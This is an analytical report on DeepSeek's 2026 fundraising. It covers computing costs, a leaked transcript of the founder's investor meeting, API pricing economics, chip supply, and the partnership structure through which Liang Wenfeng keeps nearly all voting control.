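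Demand for R1 had already caused several outages in early 2025. According to 刘's account of the transcript, DeepSeek launched a later model at a high price because it feared more demand than it could handle, and Liang later cut the price to a quarter of that. 刘 doesn't name the model, but V4 is a likely candidate, since The Decoder's *DeepSeek needs more cash* describes permanently low V4 prices winning business customers in the United States. Better engineering helped, and techbuzzchina reports that with very long texts, V4 Pro needs about 27% of the computing per token (a word or piece of a word) that its predecessor needed. But cheaper tokens also attract more users, so the total bill can still rise.

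DeepSeek's spending is the best evidence for the computing explanation. *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the company put about 11 billion yuan into AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, compared with about 1.2 billion in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 100 million yuan to nearly 1.6 billion. These figures include rented servers as well as purchases of chips and other equipment.

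High-Flyer could not have kept funding DeepSeek from its fees. At the 2026 rate, DeepSeek would spend about 19 billion yuan a year on infrastructure, nearly four times what High-Flyer may have earned in fees in 2025. In April, before these figures came out, an AI entrepreneur told Liu that Liang could not subsidize DeepSeek from High-Flyer indefinitely.

DeepSeek's reported loss for the same seven months was about 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million, which implies expenses of roughly 1.2 billion yuan, far less than the 11 billion yuan bill. Most of the 11 billion probably went on equipment or on rent paid in advance. A company records such spending as an asset and charges it against profit over the following years, even though it has already paid the cash.

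DeepSeek's spending also weakens the popular view that it did not need the money. Techbuzzchina argued that the round was more a reserve than a budget, citing a person close to the company who put annual spending at $300 million to $500 million (about 2 to 3.4 billion yuan). That estimate may have been fair for 2025, but DeepSeek spent several times as much on infrastructure alone in the first seven months of 2026.

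Techbuzzchina also pointed to DeepSeek's calculation in early 2025 that its model service could theoretically take in $562,000 a day at a daily cost of $87,000. That revenue would come to about $205 million a year, but DeepSeek's actual revenue in 2025 was about $7 million.

DeepSeek may have bought more chips in 2026 because it had raised money, so its spending that year is not clear evidence of why it sought the money. The seven-month total does not show when the spending took place. The outside investors' money arrived between late May and mid-July, so DeepSeek either spent heavily before then or spent a very large amount in the last two months of the period. In the first case, computing costs were already a reason for Liang to seek investors in April. In the second, he may only have expected those costs.

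DeepSeek's next steps suggest that he did expect it. The Decoder reported that within weeks of closing the first round, DeepSeek was planning another to pay for its own data centers and chips. By October, a source for the Shanghai Securities News put the second round's target at about 100 billion yuan, and Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) described computing as the round's main priority. An analyst quoted in that article believed DeepSeek was already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and expected most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion in 2027.

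The computing needed to train a model rises roughly with its size multiplied by the amount of text it learns from, so a model three times as large, trained on three times as much text, needs about nine times the computing. DeepSeek's designs reduce the computing needed by using only some of the parameters for each word, but larger models and more text still require more of it.

DeepSeek's salaries are small compared with its infrastructure spending. The company had about 300 employees in September, according to 黄, and Caixin's *DeepSeek Plans Major Hiring Spree After $7.4 Billion Funding Round* (2026) reported that in late June DeepSeek had begun a campaign to at least double every department. If 600 people earned 2 million yuan each, a figure assumed only for scale, the payroll would be 1.2 billion yuan a year, which is less than DeepSeek was spending on infrastructure every month.

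### Liang's own money and the rising target

Liang's reported contribution of 20 billion yuan is about ten times the $300 million that DeepSeek first asked for. If he could raise that much in May, he probably did not need outsiders for $300 million in April. Even if he had to sell investments or borrow first, he could probably have raised a tenth of the sum without giving up any of his company.

Liang's own money could not provide a credible share price, because if he had bought all the new shares himself, his staff would have been left with another internal valuation. A small sale to outsiders would solve this, and the April target of $300 million at a $10 billion valuation was small, at about 3% of the company. The need to price the options therefore explains that target better than either Mythos or computing does.

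Liang must have wanted DeepSeek to have the cash from the June deal. The company did not need to raise 50 billion yuan to establish a price for its shares, and the 20 billion he invested himself did nothing to establish one. By supplying so much of the money, he could also make the round larger without selling more of the company to outsiders, and Jiang reported that his leading role would let him continue to steer it.

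Because DeepSeek's valuation was also rising, its higher fundraising target is weaker evidence of a growing need for money than it appears. The table omits Liang's share and is based on the assumption that each valuation is post-money.

| Date of report | Sought from outsiders | Valuation | Share of DeepSeek for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | $0.3 billion | $10 billion | 3% |
| 24 April | $1.8 billion | $20 billion | 9% |
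| 4 June | about $4.4 billion (30 billion yuan) | $52–59 billion | 7.5–8.6% |

The amount of outside money grew almost fifteenfold between April and June, but the share of the company on offer grew less than threefold and had stopped growing by late April. The rest of the increase came entirely from a higher valuation. Investors were competing to get in, and Liang could raise more than twice as much money for about the same stake in DeepSeek. Any founder with a use for the cash might have accepted, even if nothing had recently alarmed him.

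Computing was the obvious use for the money, since no other known expense comes close to the size of the round. The infrastructure figures come from unnamed sources, but they are consistent with the new data center and with DeepSeek's quick return to investors. Most likely, Liang opened the talks largely to put a price on his researchers' options, found that investors would pay far more than he had expected, and decided to fund several years of chips while he could. The chips would also help him keep those researchers, because people who want to train large models will not stay for options alone if they have to wait for machines.

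Anthropic's Mythos could be the reason Liang added so much of his own money in May. But DeepSeek released V4 in the same few weeks, and he would have seen up close what serving a larger model costs, so he might well have invested as much even if Anthropic had released nothing.

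## What Liang told investors in May and whom he let in

On 20 May 2026 Liang met DeepSeek's first-round investors online for 3 hours and 44 minutes, talking for about two and a half hours and then taking questions. *DeepSeek Financing Story* (Liu Jing, 2026), an account from the WeChat outlet elsewhere, reports that most of the investors had never met him, but that DeepSeek had already settled most of the list. Liang therefore had little need to win anyone over. He told them that research would come before products, that DeepSeek would probably keep giving away its best models, and that it charged less than its customers would pay.

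### How reliable the transcript is

A transcript of about 34,000 Chinese characters began to circulate on 22 July. The business site Huxiu published it the next day as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (虎嗅, 2026), and warned that software had transcribed the audio, an AI tool had tidied the result, nobody had separated the speakers, and names and figures could be wrong. Huxiu had not heard the recording, and the date of 20 May comes from the file. The copy hosted by Gelonghui, an investment site, has speaker labels, which somebody presumably added later. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed any version.

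Some of the errors are easy to spot. Where Liang describes cutting a model's price, Huxiu's text calls the model "DDCP". iFeng Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) changed this to "DCP" and explained it as a computing technique, which DeepSeek could not put a price on.

The gist is better supported. Li and Wen (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, reported for National Business Daily that an unnamed institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for both the meeting and the content. Some of the content had also come out before the leak. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported on 22 May that Liang had told investors that open research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come before commercialization. That report was wrong about the size of the round and about Alibaba joining it. Liu Jing's June article also contained several lines that later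 appeared in the transcript.

*梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (elsewhere, 2026) lists 52 remarks. Elsewhere said it had gathered them from several sources, but the list is weaker corroboration than that suggests, because it appeared on the night the file spread and much of its wording is identical to the file's.

Liang's reaction suggests he recognized at least some of the remarks. DeepSeek paused talks on its second round in late July, partly because online reports of his comments had frustrated him, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). So the views in the transcript are probably his, but any single number in it could be a transcription error.

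### Research first, products later

Liang described progress toward AGI as a staircase. The step for 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. The step for 2026 was agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. He expected the next step to be continual learning, which nobody yet knows how to do well.

He explained the problem with an office example. After two months of getting to know a company, a new employee understands a colleague who asks for "Xiao Wang" to come over. The colleague would have to tell a current AI model who Wang is, what his job is and where to find him. Liang thought a model able to learn on the job could replace the employee and then help develop its own successor. Robots would come last, because by then AI could do most of the work of building them.

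DeepSeek would skip anything off this path. Liang called video generation a good business but said DeepSeek would not do it because it had little to do with intelligence. The company would add image handling to its models, but only as a component.

Liang described selling access to the models as a by-product. He said a few people could maintain the API, the paid interface through which other companies' software uses DeepSeek's models, without salespeople or even customer service. DeepSeek was very far from turning fully to commerce, he said, and anyone who had brought him a product plan in the past three years would have been wasting time, because the technology changed too fast. He also preferred assigned projects to take up no more than half of his employees' time, leaving the rest for whatever they wanted to explore.

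Liang said the strongest models would "probably" be open too, because he saw no clear benefit in closing them. Huxiu's summary and one of iFeng Tech's headings dropped the "probably". Fan and Li reported separately that he had pledged in at least one investor meeting to keep developing open-source models, but nobody has reported a contract clause that would require him to do so.

When an investor asked how Liang would balance pure research against the stock market, he said he wanted both. If the technology stopped advancing, DeepSeek would put all its effort into selling API access, which he thought might support a listed company by itself. He thought several hundred million dollars of API revenue was possible in 2026, and said $1 billion would roughly cover all the company's costs.

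Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that DeepSeek reached $1 billion (about 6.8 billion yuan) in annualized revenue in September, after raising its prices. DeepSeek was spending on infrastructure at a rate of about 19 billion yuan a year, so Liang's break-even figure must leave out much of the spending on chips.

### The ten-month rule

Liang told investors that DeepSeek sets its API prices so that a batch of servers, bought at market prices, earns back its cost in about ten months. He called this profit reasonable and described it as "six-fold." He did not show the calculation, but he also said that Nvidia chips could be written off over five years, which is six times the ten-month payback period.

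Under the rule, a server that costs 3 million yuan, a figure chosen only for illustration, brings in 300,000 yuan a month, or 18 million over five years. That is six times its price. Subtracting the price leaves a profit of 15 million yuan, or five times the price, before DeepSeek pays for electricity, staff and research.

The rule is also the basis of his argument that open weights do not cost DeepSeek its customers. Other companies can run DeepSeek's models on their own servers and sell access to them. A rival host that wants those customers has to match DeepSeek's price, and Liang said no outside host could make money at that price because none could run the models as cheaply. If a rival needs *k* times as much hardware to do the same work, it needs *k* times as long to earn the money back:

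payback time = 10 months × *k*

| Rival's hardware cost for the same work (DeepSeek = 1) | Payback at DeepSeek's price | Five-year income as a multiple of hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | 6 |
| 3 | 30 months | 2 |
| 6 | 60 months | 1 |
| 20 | 200 months | 0.3 |

So Liang's claim holds in full only if rivals' costs are at least six times DeepSeek's. He put Alibaba's and Tencent's costs at "several times" DeepSeek's. If that means three times, a rival could recover its money in two and a half years and then make a profit, although few people would wait that long for returns on hardware that ages so quickly. Liang would write off Huawei's chips over three years at most, so a host using them would lose money once its costs passed 3.6 times DeepSeek's.

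Liang admitted that the argument fails at higher prices. If DeepSeek charged a hundred times its costs, another host could undercut it even with costs twenty times as high as DeepSeek's. Open weights therefore limit how much DeepSeek can charge before customers have a cheaper alternative.

This is hard to reconcile with Liang's claim that DeepSeek could double its prices, lose hardly any usage, and so nearly double its revenue. People may keep using the models, but some would switch to other hosts, because at double the price even a host with costs eight times DeepSeek's could make money. Liang presented DeepSeek's low prices to investors as restraint, but his decision to publish the weights also limits how much it can charge.

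DeepSeek also helps outsiders run its models properly, which should lower those outsiders' costs over time. Liang said this didn't worry him, because the market was big enough and he was more afraid that others would run the models badly. He pointed out that DeepSeek had kept its chatbot users through 2025 even though companies with far more traffic, such as Tencent, could offer the same open model. That is decent evidence about a free chatbot, but businesses that pay by the token can compare prices and switch more easily.

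His broader case for low prices was about competition. If AI came to account for 20% of the world economy, a company that wanted 5% of the economy for itself would lose to one content with 1%, which would lose to one content with 0.1%, and so on until a company took too little to survive. The argument assumes that competitors offer much the same thing. Liang did expect large models to end up differing only in cost, timing and user experience, with cost the most important.

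Liang said employees cheered in the company chat when he cut the price of one model to a quarter of what it had been. The model was almost certainly V4, since Semafor's *DeepSeek nears 7 billion haul in first raise* reported that DeepSeek had made a 75% discount on its flagship model permanent.

### Chips and the gap with American laboratories

Liang said DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-class (Hopper) chips. Most of it had arrived in the previous month or two, and more was on the way, nearly all from Nvidia.

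That leaves fewer than 10,000 H-class equivalents before the spring of 2026, which is consistent with what DeepSeek had disclosed. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so the 10,000 A100s in Fire-Flyer 2 would count for a little over 3,000, and the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would bring the total to more than 5,000. If DeepSeek did have fewer than 10,000, Dylan Patel's guess of over 50,000 Hopper chips in early 2025 was far too high. However, Liang was raising money to buy chips, so he had a reason to understate how many DeepSeek had.

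Liang wanted to spend the new money on chips as fast as he could. Cash in the bank earned about 2%, he said, while a server paid for itself in ten months. He would be delighted to spend everything within half a year, but he did not expect to, because chips were so hard to buy at a reasonable price. He said that spending 20 billion yuan in 2026 would be an outstanding result for his purchasing department. DeepSeek had reportedly spent 11 billion yuan on infrastructure by the end of July, which suggests that it was on course to come close to that.

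Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, compared with perhaps more than 100,000 for a large internet company. Liang counted four of them as equal to one of Nvidia's newer B-series chips, which made the allotment worth about 4,000 B-series chips. Epoch AI, a research group, has a similar estimate. It rates the Ascend 950 at roughly half an Nvidia H100, which would make the allotment worth about 8,000 H100s. It also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

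Liang said he was buying the Huawei chips mainly to improve the software for them. Developers have long avoided Chinese chips because most AI code relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. DeepSeek was rewriting its code in TileLang, a simpler language that also works with other chips, and Liang said the change reduced speed by only 1% to 2%. He predicted that within a year nobody would doubt the software for Chinese chips, but he expected chip shortages to last through 2028.

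The shortage limits the size of DeepSeek's models. Liang compared models by their active parameters, the ones a model uses for each word. He put Chinese models in the tens of billions and the largest American model at about 800 billion, which is his estimate, since the leading American companies do not publish such figures. Training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's, he said, and DeepSeek could not afford it even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. That is 1 million yuan for each of the 50,000 Nvidia chips, so he was presumably allowing for high prices in China or for the experiments that precede a training run. He next planned a model with about 150 billion active parameters, which DeepSeek would start training at the end of 2026 at the earliest.

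Investors asked Liang about reaching the level of "Office" and of something the software rendered as "MIS", "MILES" and "MILOS". In context, these are very likely Anthropic's Opus models and Mythos. Liang called the first a fairly certain target and the second an uncertain one, and he said DeepSeek would not try to compete at the largest scale for now. He was therefore probably thinking about Mythos in May, as The Information later reported, but he did not tell investors that their money would be enough to match it.

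Liang was vague about how far behind DeepSeek was. In a single answer he put the lag at 12 months, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, and finally rounded it up to two years, with one-twentieth of the computing power that American companies used. iFeng Tech's summary included only the 12-to-18-month estimate. He aimed to cut the lag to six months or even three.

Liang blamed the whole gap on computing, but in a later answer he said American companies were also ahead in high-quality labeled data, the worked examples that people prepare for a model's final training. Chinese companies had started serious work on this only about six months earlier, and he thought they needed time for it more than money. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labeling data themselves.

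### How DeepSeek chose its investors

Liang told the meeting that he had picked the investors carefully, looking for those whose interests were closest to DeepSeek's and who were least hostile to it. He said that not everyone wanted the company to succeed, because it had hurt other people's business.

DeepSeek chose investors from a list of approved funds with money and a good reputation, according to Liu Jing. It first asked each investor for at least 5 billion yuan, in yuan only, and did not let investors share their allotment with others. Few Chinese venture funds could invest that much, so after some pleaded repeatedly, DeepSeek lowered the minimum to 1.5 billion yuan and let a firm combine several of its funds. The Low Down's *How DeepSeek raised its 50 billion yuan round* gives the same figures, but it summarizes the same article, so it does not independently confirm them.

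DeepSeek reportedly also preferred investors with no stake in a rival model developer. This was hardly practical, because most leading Chinese technology funds had already backed one, and Monolith was an investor in Kimi, a rival chatbot. DeepSeek could more easily insist on a ban on poaching, which in The Low Down's account also covered the other AI companies an investor had backed.

The lower minimum let many more people invest indirectly. Liu Jing counted about 100 institutions and individuals behind the funds, including insurers, local governments and the bottled-water company Nongfu Spring. DeepSeek cared whether these backers were foreign. One prominent investor that many had expected to join reportedly dropped out because it had offered part of its allotment to backers from the Middle East.

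Investors who met these conditions learned little about the business. A Chinese investor who took part in the negotiations told 刘 that DeepSeek had invited only a few institutions and attached many restrictions. This investor rated DeepSeek's technology among the best in the world but turned the deal down because the company had not disclosed enough about how it would make money or how investors would eventually sell their stakes.

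That objection was reasonable, since Liang was asking investors to wait a long time for commercial results and, reportedly, not to sell for five years. Those who accepted were relying on his record and on likely demand for the shares later. Concern about that demand eased fairly soon, since by late July DeepSeek had begun preparing to list its shares.

### What kept foreign money out

Semafor, citing Reuters, reported that geopolitical constraints limit DeepSeek's fundraising to China. This could refer to American rules, Chinese rules, or a decision Liang made in anticipation of both.

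American rules may have kept American investors away, but they would not explain why Middle Eastern money was unwelcome. There is little evidence that a Chinese rule kept foreign money out. People gave "regulatory concerns" as one reason that Hillhouse, a large investment firm that had expected to put in 5 billion yuan, did not take part, but Liu Jing does not say which regulator or rule they meant. People close to Sequoia China, which was also absent, mentioned only its overseas backers.

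The best-supported barrier to foreign investors is DeepSeek's own insistence on yuan and Chinese backers. No one has reported Liang's reasons. He may have wanted to make it easier for the national AI fund to invest or for DeepSeek to list later in mainland China, or he may have excluded foreign owners because he expected officials to object to them. In the last case, it would be hard to distinguish his choice from the government's wishes.

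The restriction probably did Liang little harm in this round. Chinese investors were competing to get in, and he doubted he could find enough chips to spend their money on. Foreign money would not have made Nvidia's best chips any easier to buy.

A separate American measure could have made them harder to buy. In 2025 a committee of US government departments approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The Trump administration then held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. The news came from a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. Asked about it on 17 June, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of misusing such lists, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting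 DeepSeek* (2026).

American companies need a license to send goods, software or technology to a company on the Entity List, and the government would probably refuse one, according to Sputnik's *美国暂缓将DeepSeek及百余家公司列入贸易黑名单* (2026), which relayed the Reuters report in more detail. The Commerce Department had added no companies to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. When news came out in mid-June 2026 that the first round was complete, DeepSeek had been approved for the list but not added to it, and the department could add it by publishing the decision. DeepSeek planned to spend most of its new money on Nvidia's chips, so being listed was a bigger risk than losing foreign shareholders.

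## The June terms and how the founder kept control

The investors who passed DeepSeek's screening put in about 31 billion yuan of the headline 51 billion. Together they received 8.8% of the company, but none except the national AI fund got voting rights.

### Who paid what

The contributions in the table are those 刘 listed in July, citing unnamed sources. The shares of Hangzhou Chengli, the first round's holding platform, come from the company registry, as reported by the STAR Market Daily. The look-through stake is each of those shares multiplied by the platform's 8.52% stake in DeepSeek.

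| Investor | Reported contribution (billion yuan) | Share of Hangzhou Chengli | Look-through stake in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | – | – |
| Tencent | 10 | over 33% | 2.8% |
| CATL and its affiliate Puquan Capital | 5 | about 16.7% | 1.4% |
| NetEase | 3 | about 10% | 0.85% |
| JD.com | 3 | about 10% | 0.85% |
| IDG Capital | 3 | about 10% | 0.85% |
| Monolith | 3 | 9.7% | 0.83% |
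| Loyal Valley (正心谷) | 1.5 | about 5% | 0.43% |
| Shixiang (拾象) | 1.5 | about 5% | 0.43% |
| National AI fund | 0.98 | none (direct shareholder) | 0.28% |
| **Total** | **50.98** | | **8.8%** |

The registry also supports the press figures for individual investors. Tencent reportedly supplied a third of the commercial investors' money, and it owns about a third of the platform. CATL's 5 billion is a sixth of that money, and its two vehicles own 11.7% and 5% of the platform, or 16.7% together.

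Several of these investors were investing money raised from others. Andon Health, the medical device maker, supplied 750 million yuan through a Shixiang partnership, which would be half of Shixiang's contribution. 叶 found five state-backed investors in the Monolith fund, including public funds from Zhejiang and Beijing. Together they hold 21% of the fund, or about 610 million yuan. Their investment carries no vote in DeepSeek, although the national AI fund's does.

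### From an investor's cash to Liang's vote

The luggage maker Anhui Korrun put 40 million yuan into the Monolith fund, which gave it 1.38% of the fund. The fund owns 9.70% of Hangzhou Chengli, and Hangzhou Chengli owns 8.52% of DeepSeek:

1.38% × 9.70% × 8.52% = 0.0114%

The look-through stake in Korrun's filing carries no vote. Korrun is a limited partner in the Monolith fund, which is a limited partner in Hangzhou Chengli, and Liang's Hangzhou Chengce votes all of Hangzhou Chengli's 8.52% stake.

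Liang can run a platform with hardly any money in it. Hangzhou Chengyan, the platform for the second round, began with registered contributions of 6,000 yuan, including 5,000 yuan (83.33%) from Hangzhou Chengce. After 31 investors joined, Hangzhou Chengce's share fell to 0.0001%, according to 智东西, but it remains the general partner.

DeepSeek had four registered shareholders after the first round. The registered capital of the two platforms and the state fund can be calculated from their percentage stakes.

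| Shareholder | Registered capital (million yuan) | Stake | Who decides its vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 5.10 | 31.01% | Liang |
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 9.90 | 60.19% | Liang, by press accounts |
| Hangzhou Chengli | 1.40 | 8.52% | Liang, through Hangzhou Chengce |
| National AI fund | 0.05 | 0.28% | The fund |

Liang therefore controls 99.72% of the votes. The entry for Ningbo Cheng'en, the partnership that owns most of DeepSeek, is the least certain because it relies on press accounts such as DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿*, an opinion column that put Liang's share of the votes before the round at 100%. He can exercise this control without being the company's legal representative, the person who signs on its behalf. That is Pei Tian (裴湉), according to 东方财富网.

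### Why the investors cannot direct the votes

Under China's Partnership Enterprise Law, limited partners may not represent the partnership to outsiders or manage its affairs, which includes voting its shares in another company. In exchange, they can lose only what they agreed to put in, while the general partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts. The general partner, Hangzhou Chengce, is a company, so that liability should not normally reach Liang's personal fortune.

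A partnership agreement can soften this default, for instance by requiring the general partner to consult the others before certain votes. Hangzhou Chengli's agreement is not public. But the registry lists the investors as limited partners and Liang's company as the general partner, and by default the law gives limited partners no votes, which matches what The Information's sources described. The evidence that the investors have no votes is therefore stronger than the evidence for the five-year lock-up, which could exist only in a private contract.

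The law does leave limited partners some rights. They can read the partnership's audited accounts, give advice, and take part in decisions to admit or release a general partner. If the general partner neglects to enforce the partnership's rights, a limited partner can sue in its own name for the partnership's benefit. The other partners can expel a general partner, but only unanimously and on grounds such as a loss it caused through gross negligence.

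Unanimity would be hard to get. Hangzhou Chengli has at least eleven limited partners, because some investors used two vehicles, and any one of them could keep Hangzhou Chengce in place by refusing to agree. 虎嗅's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026), a reprint from the magazine China Entrepreneur, suggests that Liang took several investors so that none would dominate. Even if all the limited partners agreed, they would gain control of only 8.52% of DeepSeek's votes.

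The Company Law determines what those votes can do. DeepSeek's operating company is a limited liability company, whose shareholders vote in proportion to their capital unless its articles of association, its basic rules, provide otherwise. More than half of the votes can pass an ordinary resolution. The law requires at least two-thirds for the following:

- changing the articles of association
- raising or reducing registered capital
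- merging, splitting or dissolving the company
- changing its legal form, for example into a joint-stock company before a listing

Anyone with more than a third of the votes can block these decisions. Liang passed that mark in April, when his direct stake rose to 34%, which explains the Digitimes headline *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake*. The July share issue reduced his direct stake to 31.01%, slightly under a third. With Hangzhou Chengli's votes he has 39.5%, so he could still block a major decision even if he lost control of Ningbo Cheng'en.

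That is a remote possibility, and Liang did not otherwise need the partnership to keep control. If the commercial investors had held their 8.52% directly, with full voting rights, he and Ningbo Cheng'en would still have had 91.2%. The usual account that the partnership saved his control overstates the risk in June.

The partnership's larger effect was to keep the investors from becoming direct shareholders in DeepSeek. A direct shareholder in a Chinese limited liability company has a legal right to see the company's financial reports, to buy a proportional share of any new issue unless the shareholders agree otherwise, and to sue on the company's behalf. At DeepSeek, Hangzhou Chengli has those rights, and Liang decides when it uses them. Venture investors also commonly negotiate a board seat or a veto over new share issues, however small their stake. DoNews reported that the outside investors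 got no board seats, with a possible exception for the state fund.

The arrangement also becomes more valuable to Liang each time DeepSeek sells shares. If investors held their shares directly, he and Ningbo Cheng'en would drop below two-thirds of the votes once DeepSeek had sold roughly another 27% stake, but if all new investors join platforms that he runs, his share of the votes does not fall. DeepSeek separated money from votes in the same way in its second round, according to 郑.

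### How Liang's own 20 billion yuan may have entered

Liang's own money neither went through Hangzhou Chengli nor bought him shares in July, so it most likely went in through the April share issue. Liu reports in *DeepSeek Founder Raises Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital* that DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 10 million to 15 million yuan that month, and that Liang took up the whole increase with his own money. His direct holding rose from 100,000 yuan to 5.1 million. The registry does not record how much he paid above the nominal amount.

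Suppose he paid the full 20 billion yuan. The new capital was a third of the enlarged company, which gives a post-money valuation:

20 billion yuan ÷ (5 ÷ 15) = 60 billion yuan

That is about $8.8 billion, fairly close to the $10 billion DeepSeek was asking of investors in mid-April. At the price outsiders later paid, 20 billion yuan would have bought only 5.7% of the company.

The match could be a coincidence, and the press reports don't fit it perfectly. On 8 May, after the April entry, The Information wrote that Liang planned to invest the most, and in June Reuters still described his 20 billion as a commitment. But he could have taken the shares in April and paid later. Chinese law gives shareholders of a limited liability company up to five years to pay in the registered capital they have subscribed, and a contract can set its own dates for anything above that amount.

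Any discount came at the expense of the other partners in Ningbo Cheng'en, because no outsider had invested yet. Liu put Liang's effective ownership after the increase at 84.3%, including his stake through that partnership. This implies he owns about 76% of Ningbo Cheng'en. If that share had not changed, the other partners' combined stake in DeepSeek fell in April from about 24% to 16%.

Liang might instead have paid the 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek's reserves without taking new shares. Since other people own about 23% of the company after the first round, about 4.6 billion yuan of that would in effect have been a gift to them. He could also have lent the money, or he may still owe part of it. The registry doesn't show which of these happened, and DeepSeek has published no accounts.

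If the April explanation is right, the 51 billion yuan round was two sales at very different prices. Liang got a third of DeepSeek for 20 billion yuan, and a few weeks later outsiders paid 31 billion for less than a tenth of it. He took a larger risk by going first, but he was also negotiating the later price.

### What the investors received and gave up

Besides their claim on DeepSeek's value, the investors got privileged financial information and priority in later funding rounds. EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*, which relays The Information's report, describes these benefits as common in venture capital. Here they mostly replace rights that direct shareholders would have had by law. As limited partners, the investors are entitled to see the accounts of Hangzhou Chengli, which presumably holds little except one block of DeepSeek shares, so they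 needed a contract to see DeepSeek's own figures.

Priority in later rounds was useful almost immediately, because DeepSeek opened its second round in July. Each sale of new shares reduces the percentage held by investors who can't buy more. Priority lets an investor keep its percentage by buying shares at the new price.

The investors gave up voting rights and reportedly agreed not to sell their shares for five years. A person familiar with the matter told NextFin News that Liang's team also required proof of the identities of the limited partners in every participating fund, so that shares could not end up with unknown owners.

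The investors' stakes would be awkward to sell even without the lock-up. An investor has two ways to get its money back from Hangzhou Chengli. It can sell its share of the partnership, as far as the partnership agreement allows, or Hangzhou Chengli can sell DeepSeek shares and distribute the cash. Hangzhou Chengce would decide whether to sell those shares. After the lock-up ends in about mid-2031, investors may still need Liang's cooperation, unless their contract obliges him to sell when they ask.

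Andon Health warned that its investment would take a long time to pay back, was hard to sell, and might leave it unable to exit in time, 凤凰网科技 reported. Andon's own shareholders, by contrast, could sell their shares at any time, and the share price rose by nearly 50% in five trading days in July as news of the investment spread.

Five years is a long wait for a venture fund. If a fund wants to earn 20% a year, a figure assumed for illustration, its stake has to be worth about 2.5 times as much at the end:

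1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49

DeepSeek, valued at about 350 billion yuan, would have to be worth roughly 870 billion by mid-2031, and more if it issued many new shares before then. An investor that could sell earlier might take a smaller gain after two years and invest the money elsewhere.

The commercial investors do not seem to have received a discount for accepting these terms. The national AI fund paid almost the same price per share, and it reportedly kept its vote and its freedom to sell.

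### Dual-class shares and the example of OpenAI

Many technology founders keep control by issuing two classes of shares. Suppose Lantern, the invented firm, gives its founder shares with ten votes each and sells investors shares with one vote each. The founder keeps a majority of the votes by holding more than one-eleventh of the shares (about 9.1%). China's revised Company Law has allowed joint-stock companies to issue shares with unequal votes since July 2024, and a limited liability company such as DeepSeek can set voting rights in its articles of association.

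Dual-class shares leave investors with more power than DeepSeek's arrangement does in some respects. Lantern's investors have few votes, but they can still attend meetings, vote against the founder and go to court as shareholders. If the founder sells down to a 9% stake, control passes to them. In a structure like Hangzhou Chengli, the founder casts the investors' votes as well as his own. Liang could in principle own 5% of DeepSeek and still control almost every vote if his platforms held the rest.

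If DeepSeek had given Liang and Ningbo Cheng'en ten votes per share in June and let the others hold ordinary shares directly, the commercial investors would have had about 0.9% of the votes, and so effectively no influence over any decision in 2026. The partnership differs from that arrangement mainly in what it makes possible later and in the legal rights it takes away now.

OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, also limits what its investors can decide, but a nonprofit foundation holds the power rather than a founder. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the foundation kept about 26% of the business and the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Microsoft had about 27% and could not appoint any directors, but it had valuable contracts, including rights to use OpenAI's technology through 2032 and a commitment from OpenAI to buy $250 billion of cloud computing.

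Microsoft's position was somewhat like Tencent's, with a large investment and little formal power. But OpenAI's directors, who answer to a foundation with a stated public mission, can dismiss the company's chief executive. At DeepSeek, Liang is the chief executive and controls nearly all the votes that could replace him.

OpenAI's history also shows that formal power can matter little in a crisis. In November 2023 its board, which then belonged to the nonprofit, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and gave Microsoft almost no warning. Neither the employees nor Microsoft had a vote, but nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. DeepSeek's researchers may have similar influence over Liang, given how much he fears losing them. Its investors probably have less, because they promised not to hire DeepSeek's staff.

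### The argument over founder control

The main argument for Liang's control is that it protects research with no early payoff. DeepSeek gives away its models, keeps its prices low and leaves researchers much of their time free. A board of venture investors could reasonably object to all three. DoNews argued that developers who depend on one funding round after another end up choosing the research their investors expect, and that DeepSeek's independence from outside money let it choose its research for technical reasons instead.

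DeepSeek's record before 2026 partly supports this. The company produced V3 and R1 with no outside shareholders, while many rivals had them. But one success is weak evidence for a general rule, and Liang was spending his own group's money in those years, whereas he is now spending outside investors' money as well.

Liang's large stake addresses much of that concern. After the first round he effectively owned about 77% of DeepSeek. If he wasted 10 billion yuan on a failed model, he would bear about 7.7 billion of the loss and the commercial investors about 0.85 billion. Critics of founder control usually have in mind a founder who holds most of the votes but bears little of the risk, which was not Liang's position in June 2026. If later rounds cut his ownership to 30%, he would bear only 3 billion of the same loss and could still hold nearly all the votes.

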